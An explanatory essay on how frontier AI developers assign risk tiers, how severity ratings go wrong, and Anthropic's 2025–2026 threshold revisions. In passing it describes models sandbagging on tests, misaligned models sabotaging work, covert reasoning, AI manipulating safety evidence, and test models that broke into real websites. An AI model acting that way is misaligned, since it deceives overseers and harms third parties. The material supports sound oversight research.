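# Wrong severity ratings in frontier AI risk tiers

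## How a severity tier decides which safeguards an AI developer must apply

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort them into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of duties. A developer that places a model in a higher tier must apply stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse, closer monitoring, better protection of the model's weights, or a halt to development. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone who copies them can run it.) Developers set out their tiers in public documents, usually called safety frameworks, and their own staff decide where each model belongs.

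Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The research organisation GovAI describes Anthropic's original framework in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company defined capability levels, named the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place before a model reached that level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies to write their own rules.

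A model's severity tier determines which safeguards its developer must apply, so a wrong tier leads to the wrong safeguards. Under-rating, or assigning a lower tier than the facts warrant, leads the developer to skip protections the model needs. Over-rating burdens users and developers with safeguards the model doesn't need. The two errors differ greatly in how much harm they do and in who is harmed.

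### Severity, likelihood and capability

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable the harm is. A traditional hazard analysis rates both and combines them in a grid, where a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can fall in different boxes.

AI frameworks mostly rate capability. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as developing working cyberattacks unaided, that moves a model into a higher tier. Developers consider severity when they choose the threshold. They start with a harm bad enough to worry about, trace the ways a model could help cause it, and write down the abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind defines its main thresholds this way, as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Evaluators then test whether a finished model has the listed abilities, without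 reassessing how bad the harm would be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, evaluators can measure it, the danger is new compared with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI dropped it from the framework in 2025, leaving it to usage policies and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind still has an exploratory threshold for the same hazard, which it calls harmful manipulation, and no test result explains the difference between the two companies.

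Anthropic's policy addresses "catastrophic risk", by which it means dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For novel biological weapons, its benchmark is events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Developers consider the likelihood of harm after a model reaches a tier. Once OpenAI's staff decide that a model has crossed a threshold, they assess how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's reviewers consider how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and whether a rival's model already offers the same ability with weaker protections. Two models in the same tier can therefore end up with different safeguards. Under these frameworks, a model that doesn't reach the tier doesn't get this further assessment. So a "wrong severity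 rating" in AI usually means that someone misjudged the model's capability or set the threshold at the wrong ability.

### What each tier triggers

OpenAI has two thresholds. High covers capabilities that significantly expand existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open a new kind of route without a ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal.

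Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, no longer ties future models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards matched to levels of capability. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models that do not exist yet, so it now uses the term only for protections it already has in place. For each capability threshold, the current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding than the plans, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to them on its own.

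Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It uses a numbered scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights. At the Critical levels, it also calls for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

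| Developer and tier | What puts a model there | What the tier triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A significant increase in an existing route to severe harm | Security controls as development proceeds. In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity, also safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use |
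| OpenAI, Critical | A new route to severe harm with no ready precedent | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better: classifiers that block misuse, access controls, attack testing, security for weights |
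| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early |
| Anthropic, sabotage by misaligned models | Heavy reliance on the model, wide access, some capacity for subterfuge | A published account of capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
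| Anthropic, automated research | The model could replace all Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments, published findings with outside review |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Material risk of significant harm, or enough stealth and awareness of its situation to threaten human control | An assessment of remaining risk, with safeguards in proportion |
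| Google DeepMind, Critical, misuse | Enough help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation to add expected harm at severe scale | An approved risk assessment and safety case before external release. Security Level 2+ recommended for weights |
| Google DeepMind, Critical, AI research | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any research team | The same approval, also before high-risk internal use. Security Level 3 or 4 recommended |

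Developers differ in how firmly they commit to safeguards. OpenAI states its safeguards as requirements, but it may lower them if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI publicly discloses the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind may likewise accept security below the recommended level if other companies protect similar models no better. Anthropic promises delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model capable of automating AI research and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

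OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reasonably objects that this sets no required level of assurance and so commits OpenAI to little.

 Two models can both satisfy "sufficiently" and differ a great deal in how easily an attacker gets past their defences.

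OpenAI begins rating each covered model with automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert attack testing or laboratory studies. It then judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions.

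A developer gives a model a precautionary rating when it treats the model as above a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. OpenAI did this with its model Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It tightened network and tool access, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Two days later the company released Astra broadly with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records, so a model can be broadly released even when it is in the top tier.

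OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after the August announcement, it had not yet done so. Some newer duties do not depend on a tier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release.

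### Alert thresholds

Developers test models at intervals, and models improve between tests. A developer that checks only whether a model has crossed a tier's threshold may find out months late. Google DeepMind therefore also sets a lower alert threshold, which should flag a model likely to reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

Suppose that a score of 80 on some set of tests corresponds to the Critical level, and that models typically gain 15 points between assessments. With an alert threshold of 65, a model that scores just below the threshold would typically still be below 80 at the next assessment. If models start gaining 25 points, such a model could pass 80 before the next assessment, so the developer should lower the threshold to 55 or test more often. Google DeepMind reserves both options, though it may base its alerts on expert judgement and other information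 as well as scores.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the Critical level, consults internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. But if the company judges that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because an easy test triggers the alert too early, but it also means that the people who receive the warning can change the threshold that triggers it.

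### Five ways a rating goes wrong

Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination: Astra's training data might have included the answers, so the perfect score might partly reflect memory. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it kept its high rating.

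Contamination pushes ratings up. Other faults push them down, and these worry me­asurers more.

A model that refuses dangerous requests looks harmless on a test of dangerous skills, so OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse and gives them the best supporting software available. A model might also sandbag, or perform worse in tests than in real use. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

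When a threshold is worded unclearly, careful readers can place the same model on either side of it. The resulting rating is disputed, which is different from being shown wrong by later evidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic defined doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain in a year. This definition left unclear whether a model would meet the threshold if AI tools sped research up dramatically while other things slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the trend might simply continue, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".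 Someone who cared mainly about how much research the models were doing could reasonably have decided the other way.

A rating that was correct when assigned can also become outdated. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. If a developer lets customers fine-tune a model, or publishes the weights, an assessment of the original product may also no longer apply. Developers have to balance how often they reassess a model against how thoroughly they test it. In 2024, Anthropic moved from reassessing after three months of accumulated improvements to reassessing after six, because the shorter cycle had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

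Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic nine of its policy since September 2023, with several changes to the thresholds themselves. A developer may have good reason to drop a threshold written before anyone understood the threat. But an honest correction and a convenient one look alike from outside, because in both cases a model that would have crossed the old threshold falls below the new one.

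Finally, the rater may gain from a lower tier, because in a close call the higher tier can bring safeguards that use computing power and disrupt work. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on its panel's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes that company's latest revision but faults it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, and reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold. It also warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive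 security work. None of this shows that anyone skewed a rating, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical despite these burdens.

### What each mistake costs

A developer can use standard decision theory to work out how sure it should be that a model is above the threshold before treating it that way. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, C_over the loss from applying the higher tier's safeguards to a model that did not need them, and C_under the expected harm from leaving them off a model that did.

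If the developer picks the higher tier, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_over. If it picks the lower tier, the expected cost is *p* × C_under. The higher tier is the cheaper choice whenever the second figure exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

In an example with invented numbers, over-rating a model costs $50 million in delay, computing power and lost sales. A model above the line, released without the safeguards, has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, which falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The expected harm from under-rating is therefore $5 billion. The cut-off is 50 / (50 + 5,000), or about 1%, so a developer that counted everybody's losses would apply the safeguards unless it was about 99% sure that the model was below the line.

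C_under depends on both severity and likelihood, which stayed in the background with the capability threshold. If the damage were ten times smaller, the cut-off would rise to about 9%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, under-rating would mean losing only half as much protection, and the cut-off would double to about 2%.

Now suppose the developer would bear only 2% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, while strangers bear the rest. Under-rating would cost the developer $100 million, and over-rating would still cost it the full $50 million. Its private cut-off would be 50 / (50 + 100), or about 33%.

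For example, a model might have a 10% chance of being above the line. The expected cost to society is then $500 million under the lower tier and $45 million under the higher tier. For the developer, the expected costs are $10 million and $45 million, so it does better by choosing the lower tier. It can do so without lying, even if everyone involved agrees that the probability is 10%. In this example, the developer would have to bear about 9% of the harm, more than four times its assumed share, before it did better by choosing the higher tier.

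Real developers do not have these numbers, and the harm term is especially hard to estimate. They also have motives that the calculation leaves out, including reputation and their employees' consciences. Still, the rule helps clarify the phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used about Astra and Google DeepMind uses in one of its Tracked levels. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to nearly every model, since nobody can rule anything out completely. It could reasonably mean a cut-off of 1%, but a cut-off of 33% is hard to reconcile with the wording.

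### How little a failed test proves

A rule-out is a finding that a model does not reach a threshold. This is a stronger claim than saying that testing has not shown that the model reaches it. The two are easy to confuse because both often start with the model failing a test.

Suppose evaluators ask a model 30 times to build a working attack, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *r* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *r*)^30. Setting that equal to 5% gives *r* ≈ 9.5%, so a model that succeeds nearly one time in ten would still fail all 30 attempts about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the evaluators can exclude only success rates above 9.5%.

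A 9.5% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because 50 attempts give a more than 99% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the evaluators would need 299 attempts with no successes.

It is also generous to assume that the 30 attempts are independent. If they are ten tasks tried three times each, and the model either always solves a given task or never does, the evaluators have only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the bound rises to about 26%.

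All of this applies only to the model as the evaluators ran it. A determined attacker may have better prompts, better tools, more computing power or more patience, and the statistics don't measure that difference. Thirty failures with a clumsy set-up limit only what the model could do with that set-up. OpenAI acknowledges the problem when it calls its test results a lower bound. Yet under the same framework, if a model stays below the warning scores on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. In 2024 Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

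The two calculations can be combined for the model with a 10% chance of being above the line. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fairly good test flags 70% of models above the line and wrongly flags 5% of those below it. If the model passes without a flag, the chance that it is above the line falls from 10% to about 3.4%, which is still more than three times the 1% cut-off. For an unflagged result to bring the probability below 1%, the test would have to catch more than 91% of the models above the line. A developer can seldom know whether its test does this, because it has so few such models to try it on.

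## Claude Opus 4 and the rewriting of Anthropic's thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic's tests could not clearly place Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on either side of a capability threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, Anthropic could release a model in one of two ways. It could show that the model was sufficiently far from every capability threshold and apply the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Or it could treat the model as past a threshold, apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger. A doubtful model therefore went into the higher tier, because Anthropic could not show that it was far enough from the thresholds to qualify for the lower one.

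On 22 May Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the next level, ASL-4, and it kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at ASL-2.

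Part of the evidence came from a trial that gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic described it in the two models' system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. Average scores were 25% (±13 points) for participants with only the internet, 42% (±11) for those who also had Sonnet 4, and 63% (±13) for those who also had Opus 4. The average was therefore about 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4, and about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4, as with the internet alone.

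These estimates are imprecise. Moving each average to the far end of its margin gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3 for Opus 4, and from about 0.8, which would mean no help at all, to 4.4 for Sonnet 4. The ranges overlap so much that this trial alone cannot justify putting the two models in different tiers, though Anthropic also used other tests. Producing a good plan on paper is also far short of building a working weapon. The trial is fairly good support for "cannot rule out" but would have been weak support for a firmer statement.

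### What ASL-3 added

Anthropic had sketched the new safeguards in October 2024 on a policy page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). Classifiers, separate models trained to spot dangerous content, would read both the user's request and the answer. They would update their score as the answer appeared so they could stop it partway. In slower monitoring afterward, a model that was cheap to run would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a better model. Vetted users could get exemptions. If someone found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, staff would fix the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

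The security half of ASL-3 protected the model's weights. Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to them, to grant that access only temporarily, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. When it activated ASL-3, it also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because weights are very large files, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and give staff more time to notice.

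Anthropic had narrowed this security standard eight days before applying it. Version 2.2, of 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is sensible for biological weapons, but Anthropic made it just before it would have had to meet the wider standard.

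### From test scores to staff opinion

Anthropic had a different problem with its ratings for automated AI research. It had added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how it had reduced them.

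In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for AI R&D-4, scoring so high that the results no longer helped to rule the threshold out. In one test, a model rewrites the training code of a small language model to make it run faster. Anthropic had equated a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of an expert's work, and Opus 4.6 reached about 34-fold. That score shows that the model can do a task of several hours very well, but it is little evidence of whether the model could do a job that lasts for months.

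Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. None of the 16 respondents thought that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. On 10 February Anthropic announced that the model did not cross the threshold. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

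Sixteen unanimous answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of similar staff believing the opposite, by the same arithmetic as for a model that fails every attempt at a task. Even a survey of all such staff would measure only their opinions, which can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, which evaluates frontier models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed afterwards that they had been about 20% faster. Among heavy users at Anthropic, the median estimate was that Opus 4.5 made them twice as productive, and the average estimate was more than three times.

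This could bias the rating in either direction. People who overestimate how much AI helps them should be too quick to say that it can replace a colleague, so a unanimous "no" from them is somewhat more convincing. But these people also worked for the company whose next duties depended on the answer.

METR (2026) examined the version of this argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up dramatically well before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of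 the model automating any key field. The rating was therefore probably correct, though Anthropic's published reasons did not establish it.

Anthropic had also partly avoided the question. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In effect, it agreed to do much of what the higher tier required without assigning the tier. This was a more limited version of what it had done for Opus 4.

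### Arguments in place of fixed tiers

Fourteen days after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic rewrote its entire policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the entry-level researcher threshold, and a threshold for sabotage served part of the same purpose. The new threshold for automated research applied to a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

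Version 3.0 of the policy also replaced fixed lists of controls with descriptions of what a developer should be able to argue. For known biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Strict classifiers and protection against opportunistic theft will probably be part of that argument, but a developer no longer meets the standard simply by having them in place.

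There is some reason to rely on arguments instead of a list of required controls. A company can install every control on a list and still be easy to attack, and nobody in 2023 could have written a good list for the models of 2026. But an outsider can check whether a listed control exists, whereas somebody has to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

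Version 3.0 puts those arguments among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it lists separately from Anthropic's own plans. The recommendations and plans differ widely for automated research. Anthropic recommends security that can resist the strongest states outside any credible safety regime, and internal controls that not even the chief executive could get around. It also recommends treating key safety evidence with great suspicion, because AI systems may by then do much of the analysis and be able to manipulate it. GovAI says Anthropic's own commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

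Version 2.2 had been stricter, requiring at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop states from stealing the weights, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also still had a general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### Four thresholds and the August ratings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including some it never released. A Risk Report rates the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, so a model can be well past a threshold and still have a "low" rating.

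For known weapons, the threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed still applies. It concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, records that the rating worsened retroactively, though only to "low", after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The gap deserves more attention than the one-word change in the rating because, although Anthropic had put its models in the right tier, or at least the cautious one, part of the protection that justified the tier was missing for most of a year.

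Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, lowering the level of harm required but raising the level of ability. The old threshold covered AI that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new one covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and deploy the weapon from start to finish. A model that helped such a team a great deal without replacing the specialist would have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. According to ai.rud.is, only two of the four ratings worsened in August, and the novel weapons rating was not one of them.

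The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's risk update for its Mythos Preview model rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August the company raised its rating from very low to low.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* examines the argument behind that rating. Much of the argument rests on the claim that current models are poor at covert action, such as reasoning without leaving traces, and Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. The argument also relies on the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had run evaluations in which models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites, and discovered this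 only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. His objection weakens one reason for rating the risk low, but it does not show that the risk was higher.

### Doubling the rate of progress

The fourth threshold, automated research, has caused the most trouble. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup.

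In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets from the same computing power) each grow threefold in a normal year. These gains multiply to a ninefold scale-up per year, so fitting two such years into one gives a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up.

This is hard to achieve if AI speeds up only the research. If chips and power stations arrive no faster than before, computing power still grows threefold, and algorithmic efficiency has to supply the remaining 81 / 3 = 27-fold gain. Algorithmic efficiency ordinarily grows threefold a year, so this would take three years of progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers may need to become far more than three times as productive to do it. For example, if the pace of discovery rose only with the square root of research effort, tripling the pace would take nine times the effort.

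Under version 3.0, a reader could have taken the trigger to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, specified progress, which is harder to double. It also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

Version 3.4 changed the baseline again. Progress must now be double that expected pace and also double the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also seem likely that a continued trend would lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" there.

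The second baseline can move a company whose AI tools have doubled its rate of progress from above the threshold to below it. For example, a company's progress might once have run at 9-fold a year without AI. Other factors would by now have slowed it to 3-fold, but AI tools have kept it at 9-fold. Under version 3.1 the baseline is 3-fold, and double that rate is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, so the company has reached the threshold. Under version 3.4 it must also double the old 9-fold rate, which takes 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so it falls far short. Anthropic's reason, which is a good one, is that the threshold should catch runaway AI progress that feeds on itself, and progress in this example is merely steady.

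Anthropic made this change seven days before the date that the August report covers. Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's public version of that report described a marked speed-up from AI, but one of less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2x seemed plausible.

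METR, which saw the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In Anthropic's worked example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. A normal year's progress would take 185 days instead of about 182, and no one can measure AI progress that precisely.

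METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed low risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards "not yet". So the August rating is disputed, but nobody has shown it to be wrong.

Other measures were no clearer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On AECI, the company's aggregate index of capability, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the capability of a model built for internal research. If so, the index is least reliable for the kind of model this threshold covers.

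### Anthropic crosses the line

The next change of rating appeared in Anthropic's filings to investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive drafts. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

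A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This provision is sensible because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not name the models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

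Nine days later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

### The argument over moving thresholds

Anthropic gives two reasons for rewriting its thresholds. The first is that the old ones were ambiguous, which is plainly true of "compress two years of progress". The second is a collective action problem: if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

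Invented numbers can show when this second argument holds. Suppose Anthropic's models contribute 10 units of risk and its rivals' models 40. If Anthropic pauses, its 10 units disappear, but its customers go elsewhere and its rivals may hurry. If this adds 12 units, total risk rises from 50 to 52, but if it adds only 4, total risk falls to 44. A pause backfires only when it adds more risk elsewhere than it removes, which is most likely when the company pausing is much safer than its rivals. Anthropic presents this as a situation to prepare for, and wrote in the policy that it "has not yet arisen".

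The two grounds also support different changes. Ambiguity is mainly a reason to reword a threshold, and rivals' behaviour is mainly a reason to relax what a developer must do after crossing it. Anthropic made both changes in February 2026.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic defending the rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author grants that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself in advance. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

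thezvi puts the critics' case. The original idea was an agreement in advance: if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. If a model technically crossed a line in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz now expects Anthropic, or any other leading developer, to change the line or find some way to ignore the event. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He does not object to every relaxation, since rules that can never loosen will start out too loose. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event, and wants developers to bear some real costs even when a rule has come to look silly. A developer that can redraw each line as its models approach need never cross one.

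The dates allow a partial check.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Lighter duty | ASL-3 activation seven weeks later |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Lighter duty | ASL-3 activation eight days later |
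| 24 February 2026 | Removed the entry-level researcher threshold, and replaced required safeguards with plans and recommendations | Harder to cross, lighter duty | Two weeks after Anthropic called the old threshold increasingly difficult to rule out |
| 2 April 2026 | Chose doubled progress over doubled productivity | Harder to cross than on the other reading | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
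| 26 May 2026 | Redefined the novel weapons threshold | Lower bar for harm, higher bar for ability | August report being prepared for July models |
| 8 July 2026 | Added a second baseline for doubled progress | Harder to cross | One week before the August report's coverage date |
| 10 November 2026 | Nothing: declared the automation threshold met | Planned measures apply | Public share offering approaching |

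The timing up to July supports the critics, because Anthropic repeatedly changed rules shortly before or after they began to constrain it. This does not prove bad faith. A company naturally finds the faults in a threshold when it first has to apply it, so honest corrections would come at the same times. But honest corrections should make a threshold easier to cross in some cases and harder in others, and the changes to the automated research threshold only made it harder.

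Anthropic's decision in November is evidence against the critics' stronger claim. The company had rewritten this threshold three times in five months and could have done so again, or it could have pointed to the latest model and waited. Instead, it declared the threshold met based on expectations. The share offering may have influenced the decision, since a company that plays down a known risk to investors can face lawsuits.

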